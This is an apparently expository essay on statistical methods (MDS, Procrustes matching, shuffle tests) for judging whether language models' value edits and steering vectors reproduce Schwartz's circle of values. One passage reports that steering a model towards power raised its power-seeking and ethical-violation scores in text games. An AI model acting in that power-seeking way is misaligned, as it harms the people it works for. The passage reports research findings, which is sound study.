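The rescaling depends on the type of MDS. Ratio MDS multiplies every dissimilarity by the same number, and interval MDS may also add a constant. Ordinal MDS, the usual choice in research on values, allows any rescaling that keeps the dissimilarities in the same order.

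If the correlation *r* between any two values equals the cosine of the angle between them on the circle, then √(1 − *r*) is proportional to the straight-line distance between their points. MDS on these distances would then reproduce the circle exactly, with zero stress.

Ordinal MDS uses only the order of the dissimilarities, so it would draw the same circle even if opposite values correlated positively, for example at 0.2, with neighbouring values at 0.8. *Neural network embeddings* stresses how much Schwartz's theory depends on negative correlations between opposed values, and an ordinal map cannot show whether there are any. Edits that make a model more emphatic about everything raise all the correlations between columns, so the researcher should subtract the row means first and publish the correlations with the map.

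### One edit, two edits, three edits

A single edit cannot produce a map, because it gives each value only one number and there is nothing to correlate. Two edits give each value two numbers, but any two pairs of numbers correlate at either +1 or −1, so the map would place every value at one of two points.

With three edits, the map is always a perfect circle, whatever the shifts are. Each value has a profile of three shifts, one per edit. Correlation doesn't depend on a profile's average or overall size, and without those, the three numbers reduce to an angle on a plane. Ratio MDS therefore places the ten values on a circle with zero stress, and only their order around it can count for or against the theory.

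With more edits the circle is no longer guaranteed, but a rounded map is still weak evidence for Schwartz's circle. Mair and colleagues note that points tend to settle into concentric circles when the dissimilarities barely differ. For example, if each of ten edits raised its own target and changed nothing else, there would be no spillover, but every pair of columns would correlate at −0.11. All 45 dissimilarities would then be equal, and the map would still look round.

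The solution is to correlate two values using only the edits that targeted neither. In this example only zeros would remain, so the researcher would see that there was nothing to map.

### Low stress comes easily

Ten points on a plane have 20 coordinates. Sliding or turning the whole map changes none of the distances, so the program has 17 free values to adjust to match 45 dissimilarities. It will reach a fairly low stress with almost any data.

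Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, gives the stress that purely random dissimilarities produce:

| Number of points | Ordinal MDS, average | Ordinal MDS, lowest 5% | Interval MDS, average | Interval MDS, lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.060 | below 0.003 | 0.138 | below 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.190 | below 0.153 | 0.236 | below 0.204 |
| 20 | 0.298 | below 0.283 | 0.318 | below 0.304 |

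Under an old rule of thumb, a stress of 0.20 is poor, 0.10 is fair and 0.05 is good. By that rule, random data for six points are nearly good. A stress of 0.20 is higher than the average for random data with ten values, but far lower than random data give with 19 or 20. The type of MDS matters as much as the number of points. When Mair and colleagues scaled the same correlations between eight intelligence-test items, the stress was 0.227 with ratio MDS, 0.080 with interval MDS and 0.015 with ordinal MDS.

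A map with high stress can still be accurate. In Borg's simulations, interval maps of 20 points had an average stress of 0.182 when the random errors varied about as much as the true distances. The coordinates of those maps still correlated at 0.92 with the true ones, because each point's position depends on 19 distances and much of the error averages out. This averaging is a reason to prefer the longer lists of values, and Borg advises against two-dimensional MDS with fewer than ten points.

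*Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding* recommends several diagnostics, permutation tests in particular, instead of rules of thumb for stress. A permutation test shuffles the data and redraws the map many times, then compares the stress of those maps with that of the original. Lower stress in the original shows only that the data have some structure that fits on a plane, which could be a grid or a circle with the values in the wrong order.

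### Where the points start

In step 5, the program stops when no small move lowers the stress, even if a very different arrangement would fit better. Borg and Mair (2017), in *The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling*, ran ordinal MDS from 100 random starts on artificial distances from a grid of nine points. Some runs recovered the grid, while others collapsed the nine points into the corners of a triangle. Both results had a stress of 0.002.

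They then mapped Schwartz's ten values using the ratings of 327 psychology students, and found four maps with almost the same stress:

- One, at 0.127, matched the theory's order perfectly.
- Two, at 0.128, had the right order but placed achievement too close to the centre.
- One, at 0.129, swapped conformity and tradition.

A researcher who drew only one map could have reported any of these. Borg and Mair recommend comparing the maps from many starts and choosing the most interpretable one with acceptable stress. This is sensible for exploring data but not for testing the circle, because if "interpretable" means "in Schwartz's order", the researcher is choosing a map because it fits the prediction.

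Starting the points in the theoretical order is common and defensible in human research, where hundreds of earlier studies support that order. For a language model, the order is still in question. If there is no spillover, all the dissimilarities are equal. A program that started from an evenly spaced circle could then only enlarge or shrink it, because the sideways pulls on each point would balance. The output would be Schwartz's circle in perfect order, even though the edits had not spilled over at all.

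With ratio MDS, the stress of 0.34 would at least be a warning. Ordinal MDS usually lets equal dissimilarities become unequal distances, so its stress would be zero. Noise in real shifts would disturb this balance, but the points would start in the predicted order and little would move them out of it.

A safer method is to keep the points fixed, so that starting positions no longer matter. Mair and colleagues' software can calculate the stress of a theoretical map without moving its points. The researcher can then compare the stress of Schwartz's circle with that of the same circle with its values reordered.

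### Matching one map to another

MDS maps have no natural orientation or size, so power may land at the top of one map and on the left of another. *Procrustes matching* removes these differences. It slides the second map until the two centres coincide, rotates it, flips it if necessary, and then enlarges or shrinks it to bring each point as close as possible to its counterpart. The fit is:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances between matched points ÷ sum of squared distances of the first map's points from their centre)

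When the theoretical circle is the first map, R² measures the fit that would otherwise be judged by eye. But Procrustes matching always produces some agreement, because it uses the rotation, reflection and size that fit best. Borg compared pairs of random ten-point maps and found that their coordinates correlated at 0.44 on average after matching. The congruence coefficient, another common measure, is even easier to misread. It averaged 0.83 for those random pairs, just below the range of 0.85 to 0.94 that a convention from factor analysis calls "fairly similar".

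For an evenly spaced circle, the chance level is easy to derive. If *n* points have random, normally distributed coordinates, their variation spreads evenly over *n* − 1 independent patterns. One pattern matches the circle and another matches its mirror image, and Procrustes matching uses whichever fits better. Each captures 1/(*n* − 1) of the variation on average, and the better of the two captures one and a half times as much. The full formula is:

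P(R² exceeds *r*) = 2(1 − *r*)^(*n* − 2) − (1 − 2*r*)^(*n* − 2)

The last term drops out when *r* is above one half.

| Number of points | Average R² for random points | R² that random points exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 19 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

### A map of directions inside three models

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* applied Procrustes matching to directions in a model's activations, not to shifts in its answers. For each of the ten values, one direction came from answers the model gave without a value prompt, and another came from answers it gave when told to prize that value. The *shared axis* is the main direction the two have in common.

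The study drew the map with principal component analysis, a relative of MDS that finds the flat view preserving the most variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, this view kept 72.5% of the variation among the ten axes. A flat view of ten directions at right angles to one another would keep only 22%, so a flat map distorts these axes fairly little.

The study then matched the maps to Schwartz's circle, first by his four higher-order groups and then by all ten values. It compared the results with those from random directions and from the real axes with shuffled labels. The last column shows the results of applying the formula above to the published fits.

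| Map | Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels | Random points that fit as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 17% |
| Four groups | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 33% |
| Four groups | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 25% |
| Ten values | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 12% |
| Ten values | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 21% |
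| Ten values | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 19% |

*Dual Mechanisms* describes the match for the four groups as strong. The fit is 0.71, but random directions reach 0.56. Four groups can also be arranged around a circle in only three distinct orders, which is too few for a shuffle test to reach significance.

For ten values, the study reports a statistically significant match, mainly because the shared axes clearly beat the average for shuffled labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% interval for shuffled labels runs only from 0.160 to 0.181. Individual shuffles vary much more than that, so the interval must describe the average over many shuffles. Significance depends on how often a single shuffle would fit as well as the real labels, which the formula suggests is about one time in eight for the best of the three models. Even if the three results were independent, their combined p-value would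 be about 0.10.

The random directions also fit surprisingly well. They score 0.23 to 0.25 and nearly tie with the shared axes in two of the three models, even though they have no connection with the names of the values and should fit no better than shuffled labels do. The appendix that reports these scores doesn't explain why they are so high. Whatever raised them may have raised the scores of the shared axes too.

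The results therefore support the modest claim that, in Qwen2.5-7B, the shared axes are closer to Schwartz's arrangement than either benchmark is. The other two models add little support, and none of the three gives good evidence for Schwartz's order of all ten values.

### Maps of model answers beside a map of people

Rozen and colleagues got much stronger results, using maps drawn from models' answers. They gave the 57-item questionnaire to six models, 300 times for each kind of prompt, and correlated the 19 value scores across the 300 sessions. They then drew an MDS map for each model and kind of prompt and matched it to a map of Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data.

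The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a particular value, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as someone with a particular title and surname. The table gives the sum of squared differences from the human map, so a lower number means a closer match. All results are at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes answers vary from run to run.

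| Model | Basic | Value | Demographic details | Invented character | Surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

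The pattern was similar at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. Across both temperatures, the sums ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 when the prompt named a value and from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt. The only prompt to beat the value prompt was the one with demographic details, in Gemma 2 27B, by 0.15 to 0.17. Asking the questions one at a time made little difference to the value prompt's results in the two Llama models.

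Rozen and colleagues report no benchmark from random maps, but we can estimate one from their figures. They give correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the human structure and the value-prompt results, which agree with the sums if each sum equals 1 − R². On that scale, 19 random points would average about 0.92 and fall below 0.80 only 5% of the time. GPT-4's basic-prompt maps, at 0.88 and 0.92, are therefore about as far from the human map as random points would be. The value-prompt maps are much closer to it than chance would produce.

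The poor basic-prompt maps don't show that the models lack a circle, because those sessions all used essentially the same prompt and Rozen and colleagues observed very little variation between them. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, some values had exactly the same score in every session, so their correlations couldn't be calculated. When the prompt mentions a different value each time, the scores should vary, and the map shows which of them vary together.

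These maps are close to a column-by-column map of shifts, since the missing baseline doesn't affect the correlations. Their match with the circle also depends on spillover, because prompts that moved only the value they named would leave the other values in no particular order. But the evidence is weaker than 300 sessions would suggest. Rozen and colleagues list only 20 value phrases, so at temperature 0 the sessions probably contain little more than 20 distinct profiles.

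They also looked at the scores directly, arranging the 19 values for each value prompt by their position relative to the named one and averaging over all the prompts. Every value appears once at every position, so a model's general tendency to favor benevolence, for example, cancels out. The averages fell with distance from the named value and followed a sine-like wave in every model except Gemma 2 9B. Yet the maps for Gemma 2 9B, at 0.10 and 0.11, matched the human one about as well as any. Correlations don't reflect how far each value moves, so a model's map can closely match the human one even if its shifts don't follow the cosine.

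## How do randomization tests tell a circular pattern from chance?

Most of the benchmarks for chance given so far assume independent, normally distributed noise. A *randomization test* builds its benchmark from the measured shifts instead. The researcher calculates how well the shifts fit the circle, shuffles the names of the values, calculates the fit again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real names. If the names don't matter, the real order is equivalent to a random shuffle, so it is unlikely to fit better than nearly all the others.

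### Shuffling one edit

With a single edit, the researcher leaves the target in place and shuffles the other values' shifts among themselves. Any measure of fit works, but if it is the number of correct predictions about which of two values shifts higher, we can count the shuffles exactly.

In the invented power edit, 28 of the circle's 32 predictions were right and three were wrong, for a score of 28 − 3 = 25. The nine shifts can be assigned to the nine values in 9! = 362,880 ways. Swapping the shifts of two values at the same distance from power doesn't change the score, and there are four such pairs, so this total counts each distinct arrangement 2⁴ = 16 times. That leaves 22,680 distinct arrangements, of which 69 score 25 or more. The p-value is 69/22,680, or about 0.003.

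The published power edit of GPT-4o gets only one prediction wrong. Just five arrangements do as well, so p is 0.0002. But this edit was the best of ten, and a fair correction for that would multiply p by about ten. No edit of ten values can have a p-value below 16/9!, or about 0.00004.

Unlike the noise formula for the cosine, shuffling can also account for a researcher trying three positions for tradition and keeping the best one. If the researcher also keeps the best of the three positions for each shuffle, the benchmark rises by the right amount.

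### Shuffling a whole matrix

An edit-by-value matrix needs a different shuffle. Shuffling each row separately would treat ten edits as ten independent pieces of evidence. If the answers that count towards power also count towards achievement, the two values will move together under every edit, and separate shuffles would count that one overlap ten times.

The usual solution is to shuffle the rows and columns together:

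1. Calculate the fit across the spillover cells, for example the average of the correlations in the rows.
2. Put the list of values in a random order, and rename both the rows and the columns from that one list.
3. Calculate the fit again, keeping the theoretical distances as they were.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that fit at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles).

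The test shuffles the value names in the same way for rows and columns, so if power's row is relabeled "tradition", its column is too. This keeps each edit's direct effect on the diagonal, separate from spillover. Shuffling only the columns would move the large direct effects into other cells. If the fit included the diagonal, the real names would then fit better than shuffled ones merely because the edits had changed their target values.

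The ones added in step 5 count the real order of the names as one of the possible orders. With 5,000 shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/5,001. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) points out that a p-value at that limit means none of the 5,000 shuffles was as extreme as the real result, not that the probability is zero.

Ecologists call this a Mantel test, after Nathan Mantel, who introduced it in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Social network researchers call it the quadratic assignment procedure, or QAP. Both versions shuffle the objects, here the values, and not the individual pairs. *Combinatorial data analysis* (Hubert and Arabie, 1989) constructs its reference distribution the same way.

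For GPT-4o's ten edits, the fixed-peak correlations averaged 0.40. If the rows were independent, the average for shuffled names would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, making 0.40 very unlikely by chance. Rows that resemble each other make the shuffled averages vary more, but on an evenly spaced circle of ten values, the standard deviation under a joint shuffle can't exceed √(2/(10 × 7)), or 0.17, whatever the shifts are. At most a few shuffles in a hundred would then give an average as high as 0.40, and probably far fewer would. So the weak circular pattern in those edits is unlikely to be due to chance, although shared replies could still have caused it.

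### Counting order predictions

Psychologists who study career interests have used a version of this test for decades. John Holland's theory places six types of interest (realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional) around a circle. Researchers judged by eye whether a table of correlations or a map fit the circle, until Hubert and Arabie published a randomization test of hypothesized order relations in 1987. *The Structural Validity of Holland's R-I-A-S-E-C Model* (du Toit and de Bruin, 2002) describes the test step by step.

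First, the researcher lists every prediction of the form "this pair should correlate more strongly than that pair". Six types make 15 pairs, of which six are neighbours, six are two steps apart and three are opposites. Every neighbouring pair should correlate more strongly than every pair two steps apart (6 × 6 = 36 predictions) and every opposite pair (6 × 3 = 18). Every pair two steps apart should also correlate more strongly than every opposite pair (6 × 3 = 18), which brings the total to 72 predictions.

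Ten values spaced evenly around a circle form ten pairs at each of the four shorter distances and five opposite pairs. Comparing pairs across the four shorter distances gives 6 × 100 = 600 predictions, and comparing those pairs with the opposite pairs gives 4 × 50 = 200, for a total of 800.

The researcher then counts how many predictions the data meet and calculates the *correspondence index*:

index = (predictions met − predictions violated) ÷ all predictions

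The score is 1 when the data meet every prediction, 0 when they meet as many as they violate, and −1 when they violate them all. The researcher then relabels the types in all 720 possible ways to see how often another labelling fits the predictions at least as well.

du Toit and de Bruin applied the test to black South African students from two provinces. Among the 144 men from the Eastern Cape, the correlations met 53 of the 72 predictions, with p = .07. Among the 459 men from the North West, they met only 48, yet p was .03. By the formula, the indices are 0.47 and 0.33 (the published ones are slightly higher). The group with the worse fit therefore had the "significant" result.

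This happens because every shuffle uses the same correlations as the original. Six types can be ordered around a circle in only 60 distinct ways, and p-values of .07 and .03 correspond to four and two of those 60. In the Eastern Cape data, a few other orders fit at least as well as Holland's. In the North West data, Holland's order fit poorly, but nearly every other order fit worse. du Toit and de Bruin sensibly concluded that the model fit none of their four groups well, since the benchmark index for the United States was 0.70.

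The index can also be used for value edits, but it is better to count only predictions within a row, because comparing a cell from a strong edit with one from a weak edit reveals little about the circle. With ten values, each edit then has 32 predictions, and a full matrix has 320. The invented power edit has an index of 25/32, or 0.78. Correlations between columns form an ordinary symmetric table, so the original index applies unchanged, and *RTHORR*, a package for the statistics program R, computes it.

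### When there are too few orders

Turning a circle or flipping it over leaves every distance the same. With *n* evenly spaced values there are *n* rotations, and each has a mirror image, so 2*n* of the *n*! shuffles always fit exactly as well as the real order. This sets the smallest p-value that a joint shuffle can give:

| Number of values | Order predictions | Possible shuffles | Shuffles that change no distance | Smallest p-value |
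|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 72 | 720 | 12 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 800 | 3,628,800 | 20 | 0.000006 |
| 20 | 16,200 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 40 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With 20 values nobody can try every order, so the number of sampled shuffles sets the limit in practice.

Schwartz's four higher-order groups are too few for a randomization test, because four groups have only three possible circular orders and p therefore can't fall below 1/3, as the row for four values shows. In the experiment of Maio and colleagues, the group opposite the promoted one fell by 2.26 places on average, while the other two groups fell by an average of 0.14. This clearly fits Schwartz's order, but that order is only the best of three, so p is 1/3. It would still be 1/3 if the opposing groups had fallen by just a hundredth of a place more than the rest.

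This doesn't weaken the experiment itself. Maio and colleagues assigned students to conditions, so a researcher can shuffle the students among conditions instead of the names of the value groups. That tests whether promoting some values changed the ranking of the others, and the 166 students can be shuffled in an enormous number of ways. The test can show that the fall in the opposing group of values was unlikely to be chance, but it can't show that a circle predicts the falls better than some other theory would.

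Studies of language models have had the same limit. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained classifiers to detect each of six moral foundations in a model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether the resulting directions form the two families of three that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. There are 20 ways to assign six foundations to a first and a second group of three, but each split appears twice, once with the groups reversed. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson reports no evidence for the two families and adds that the test could not have reached significance.

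A lower limit on p just under 0.05 is more misleading. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), one test has 21 possible labellings, and the real one ranked first in every model. That gives p = 1/21, or 0.048, which looks significant each time. But p would be 0.048 however small the real labelling's lead, and the paper warns that the p-values "should not be read as evidence". It relies on the size of the separation and its consistency across models, which is also the best anyone can do with four groups of values.

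### Why 190 pairs are not 190 observations

Twenty values make 190 pairs, and each value belongs to 19 of them. If poor examples make one steering vector inaccurate, all 19 similarities that involve it are affected. The standard formula for the p-value of a correlation assumes that errors in different pairs are independent. Abootorabi and colleagues used that formula for their steering vectors, so their p-values need checking with a joint shuffle.

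A joint shuffle increases the spread of chance correlations at most slightly. Their standard deviation would be 1/√189, or 0.073, for 190 independent pairs, and can be no higher than 1/√170, or 0.077, under a joint shuffle. The increase is small because every value on an evenly spaced circle has the same set of distances to the others. An error that makes one vector look more similar to all the rest raises its similarity to near and distant values equally, so it doesn't improve the fit.

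The tail of the distribution matters more than its width. If the 20 vectors have little structure, the shuffled correlations should roughly follow a bell curve, and about 0.5% of them would exceed 0.2. If the vectors instead form a clear pattern unrelated to Schwartz's circle, such as two tight clusters, most shuffles would fit badly and a few would fit very well by accident. A rough calculation suggests that about 3% would then exceed 0.2. Even then, fewer than one in a thousand would exceed 0.5.

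So the strongest correlations, near 0.5, should easily remain significant under a joint shuffle, although a p-value of 10⁻¹³ is hard to believe. The correlations near 0.2 are more doubtful. They include those for the unsteered base model and for three of the steering methods in the instruction-tuned model, with published p-values of 0.001 to 0.005. The true p-values could be 0.03. Each might still pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when the study reports many such correlations.

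Anyone who has the vectors could settle the question in seconds by running the shuffles. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) ran a joint shuffle on a table of similarities between personality traits. The model's table correlated with the human one at 0.765, and the shuffle gave p below 0.0001.

### What a small p-value rules out

A shuffle test checks whether the names of the values matter at all, and they would matter in many patterns besides the circle.

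Suppose ten values form two blocks of five neighbours on the circle. Values in the same block have a similarity of 1 and values in different blocks have a similarity of 0, so similarity doesn't decline gradually with distance. This pattern meets 360 of the circle's 800 predictions, violates 60 and leaves 380 tied, which gives a correspondence index of (360 − 60)/800, or 0.38. There are 126 ways to divide ten values into two groups of five. Only five keep both groups together on the circle, and no other division scores as high. The p-value is therefore 5/126, or 0.04, which would count as support for the circle. With 20 values in two blocks of ten, p falls to about 0.0001, although the pattern is no more circular than before.

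In *Testing models for the structure of vocational interests*, Gati (1982) objected that researchers studying career interests had rejected a random arrangement and concluded that the circle was right. Gati reanalysed 13 of their data sets and rejected a random arrangement in 11, but a stricter test of all the circular model's predictions supported it in only two. Gati's own model, which sorts interests into a hierarchy of groups, passed the stricter test in six of ten.

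The order test has the same problem. *The structure of vocational interests in Germany* applied it to Holland's circle and to two rival models built from groups, and the test supported all three. Confirmatory factor analysis of the same data supported only the circle. In *An examination of the structure of Roe's eight interest fields*, Tracey and Rounds used both methods to compare five models on 24 correlation tables, and a circular model and a hierarchical one tied for best. A significant result for the circle is therefore much more informative if the researcher also reports how well group-based models fit.

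### Shuffles that leave the groups alone

A better way to test whether the circle adds anything to Schwartz's four higher-order groups is to shuffle values only within their own group. Power can swap with achievement, for example, but not with benevolence, so every shuffle preserves the differences between groups. If all the values in each group shifted by the same amount, every shuffle would fit equally well and p would be 1. A small p-value means that the order within the groups matters too, as a circle requires.

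Shuffling values only within their groups leaves far fewer possible arrangements. With ten values, self-direction and stimulation can swap, as can achievement and power, and benevolence and universalism. The three conservation values can be ordered in six ways, and hedonism stays fixed between its two groups. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.02, so almost no result short of a perfect order would be convincing.

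The list of 20 values allows many more arrangements. If the three values on the borders between groups (hedonism, face and humility) stay in place, the others can be arranged in 3! × 3! × 5! × 6! ways, or about 3.1 million. But many of these arrangements separate closely related values, such as the two conformity values. The real order could then fit the data better than the shuffled ones just because following rules and not upsetting people are similar, which nobody disputes. Moving closely related values as a single block avoids this problem but brings the number of arrangements back to 48.

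Geneticists have given similar advice. Populations that live farther apart often differ more genetically, but two clusters of populations can produce that correlation even if distance has no effect within either cluster. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Isolating isolation by distance* (2012), Patrick Meirmans proposed testing for the effect of distance within each cluster, and warned that dividing the data makes a real effect harder to detect.

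Another option is to keep the full shuffle but remove the part of the correlation that groups explain. *Implicit Personality Representations* did this because some traits are near-synonyms, so a model that captured only synonyms would already match much of the human table. After controlling for clusters of traits, the correlation fell only from 0.765 to 0.708. A similar result for values would be good evidence that a model represents more than a few clusters of related words.

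### The dispute over Mantel tests

Ecologists have argued about Mantel tests for years. One objection, which also applies to values, is that the tests can give too many false alarms when both measurements vary smoothly. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated measurements at 50 locations, each varying smoothly from place to place, as temperature and altitude do. A test with a 5% threshold should give a false alarm 5% of the time. When the variation was smoothest, the Mantel tests gave false alarms 25% to 40% of the time, and up to 55% of the time with 200 locations.

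Shuffling can make unrelated patterns look connected because it destroys their smoothness. Two smooth patterns often resemble each other by chance, since each has only a few peaks and troughs to line up. A shuffled pattern is rough and rarely resembles a smooth one. The real pair therefore matches more closely than most of the shuffled pairs, even when there is no connection between the two patterns.

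A *partial* Mantel test, which controls for a third set of distances, gave false alarms nearly as often in the simulations, although many researchers had believed it solved the problem. It worked when the smoothness was just a straight-line trend across the map, but real patterns are seldom that simple. This is a reason to be cautious about using partial correlation to control for groups of values. Shuffling within the groups does not depend on how well a regression captures the groups.

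Pierre Legendre and Marie-Josée Fortin concluded in 2010 that the tests were valid. Guillot and Rousset reply that the simulations behind this conclusion either lacked smooth variation or had it only on a scale too small to matter. Legendre and colleagues later took a middle position. As The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* (2015) summarises it, the test is sound and remains suitable for questions that are actually about dissimilarities, but geneticists had used it on the wrong kind of data. Guillot and Rousset had already rejected a similar defence, arguing that a hypothesis is always about whatever produced the distances and that a distance table is only a way of displaying it.

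Guillot and Rousset agree that the test is valid in its simplest use, which is checking whether one measurement has any spatial pattern, provided that the measurement behaves the same way everywhere on the map. Schwartz's circle is a fixed layout, so a joint shuffle is a fair test of whether a model's value shifts are related to position on it.

The randomization test is less fair for the more interesting possibility that the model has its own smooth organisation of values, learned from how words are used, which lines up with Schwartz's only by chance. Because both patterns would be smooth, the test would give false alarms too often. The same problem arises when a judge that confuses neighbouring values scores a single edit, because the judge's errors are smooth around the circle and shuffling makes them rough.

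For data on a regular grid, Guillot and Rousset mention an alternative that keeps the smoothness by sliding the whole pattern along the grid instead of scrambling it. On a circle, this means rotating an edit's shifts so that neighbours remain neighbours, and checking whether the fit is best in the pattern's real position. The researcher first has to replace the target's own shift with something neutral, such as the average of the others, or a successful edit with no spillover would pass the test. Ten values have only ten rotations, so the p-value for one edit can't be below 0.1. Rotating each of ten edits by its own random amount gives ten billion combinations, but this again treats the edits as independent.

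## Could something other than a circle of values produce the pattern?

An edit towards power may simply make a model less kind. Its benevolence and universalism scores would then fall, as the circle predicts, even if nothing in the model resembled a circle of values. Similar questions and judging errors can produce other parts of the pattern.

### One axis from kind to unkind

Suppose values differ within a model only in how kind they are. Benevolence and universalism are at the kind end, power and achievement are at the unkind end, and stimulation and conformity are in the middle. On an evenly spaced circle of ten values, this axis runs from midway between power and achievement to midway between benevolence and universalism. If every value shifts in proportion to its position on the axis, the shifts from a power edit form a perfect cosine around the circle, peaking 18 degrees from power.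 The fitted peak of the invented power edit was 18 degrees from power, with a standard error of about 11 degrees, so that edit can't distinguish this explanation from a circle of values.

Edits towards achievement, benevolence and universalism do little to distinguish a circle of values from a single kindness axis, because they all move the model along that axis. An edit towards self-direction is more useful. If the values form a circle, stimulation should rise by 0.81 points for each point that self-direction gains, and conformity should fall by 0.81. If there is only a kindness axis, neither should move, whether the edit makes the model kinder or less kind. A conformity edit gives a similar test, since on the circle it should lower stimulation and self-direction.

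The table shows the fixed-peak correlations with the circle, leaving out the target, that a kindness axis alone would produce if each edit pushed the model towards the end of the axis nearer the edit's target. The last column averages the GPT-4o results calculated earlier from Han and colleagues' published shifts.

| Edited values | Kindness axis only | Perfect circle | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
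| Power, achievement, benevolence, universalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Hedonism, self-direction, security, tradition | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Stimulation, conformity | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

A kindness axis would give the ten edits an average correlation of 0.59, higher than GPT-4o's 0.40, so a good average can't rule it out. The stimulation and conformity edits are better evidence, because a kindness axis predicts no correlation for those two edits and GPT-4o's average was 0.39. That suggests a second dimension, but two edits are too few to be sure, because the average of two such correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.25 by chance.

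A full edit-by-value matrix allows a stronger test. The cosine that the circle predicts is the sum of two products:

cos(angle of edit − angle of value) = cos(angle of edit) × cos(angle of value) + sin(angle of edit) × sin(angle of value)

The kindness axis supplies only the first product when angles are measured from one of its ends. A researcher can remove the part of the matrix that kindness explains and check whether the rest still follows the crossing axis, which has openness to change at one end and conservation at the other.

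Similarities between steering vectors have the same weakness. Even if the similarity of two vectors depended only on the product of their values' positions on one axis, the similarities among 20 values would correlate at 0.70 with the circle's predictions. The highest such correlation that Abootorabi and colleagues report is 0.53. Their plot of the vectors from one method separates openness to change from conservation, which kindness alone wouldn't do, but they don't report a separate measure of that second dimension.

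Some evidence suggests that value edits change how kindly a model behaves. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tested steered models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that scores power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power raised both scores, and steering towards benevolence lowered both. The steering vectors therefore affect behaviour beyond questionnaires, but the circle of values and the alternative explanation both predict this result.

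An older study clearly found only one of the circle's two dimensions. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) counted value-related words in ChatGPT's answers, mapped the values and rotated the map to match the theory. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the first dimension scored 0.83 to 0.92 across three kinds of prompt, but the second scored only 0.41 to 0.53. The overall scores were still 0.92 to 0.93, so they don't reveal the weak match on the second dimension.

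### Questions that mean nearly the same thing

Someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", because the statements have similar meanings. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) measured how far such similarity explains the results of surveys about leadership, motivation and work, using language algorithms to estimate how close the questions were in meaning. These estimates explained 60% to 86% of the variance in people's response patterns. The exception was a personality test. They had expected this because designers of such tests sometimes avoid near-synonyms.

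Text similarity also predicts much of the structure of Schwartz's questionnaire. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* applied an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to the 57 PVQ-RR items. It subtracted the average of all 57 lists from each one, then compared the 19 values. Across the 171 pairs of values, the similarities correlated at 0.74 with the correlations between people's value scores, and MDS placed the values in a rough circle. The embedding model did not answer the questionnaire, so neither result required it to hold any values.

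Suppose an edit's shifts correlate at 0.6 with text similarity and have no other connection to human values. Because text similarity correlates at 0.74 with the human value structure, the shifts would still correlate with that structure at 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44, which is the baseline for this edit. To test whether the circle predicts anything more, a researcher could measure how similar the text behind the edit is to each value's questions, then check whether distance on the circle predicts the differences between shifts that this similarity doesn't explain. Lehtonen, Buder-Grondahl and Nordhoff, in *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses*, propose using synthetic data to estimate the influence of similar wording on survey answers.

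Similarity in meaning may also cause real spillover, not just measurement error, since a model may have learned from text that power and achievement go together. Testing behaviour that shares little wording with the edit would help distinguish a real change from agreement with similar sentences. For example, the model could divide money with a partner, as students did in Schwartz's 1996 experiment.

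Scoring can also create correlations between values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) assigns questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to Schwartz's ten values, and counts a question with several labels towards each of them. If two values have five questions each and share two, their scores will correlate at 0.4 even when the answers to different questions are unrelated. Giving each value its own questions doesn't fully solve this. In Han and colleagues' data, items in the 21-item portrait questionnaire correlated with an average of 2.62 values each. They reasonably see this as a natural result of how values are related, but it means the items can't provide independent evidence of that relationship.

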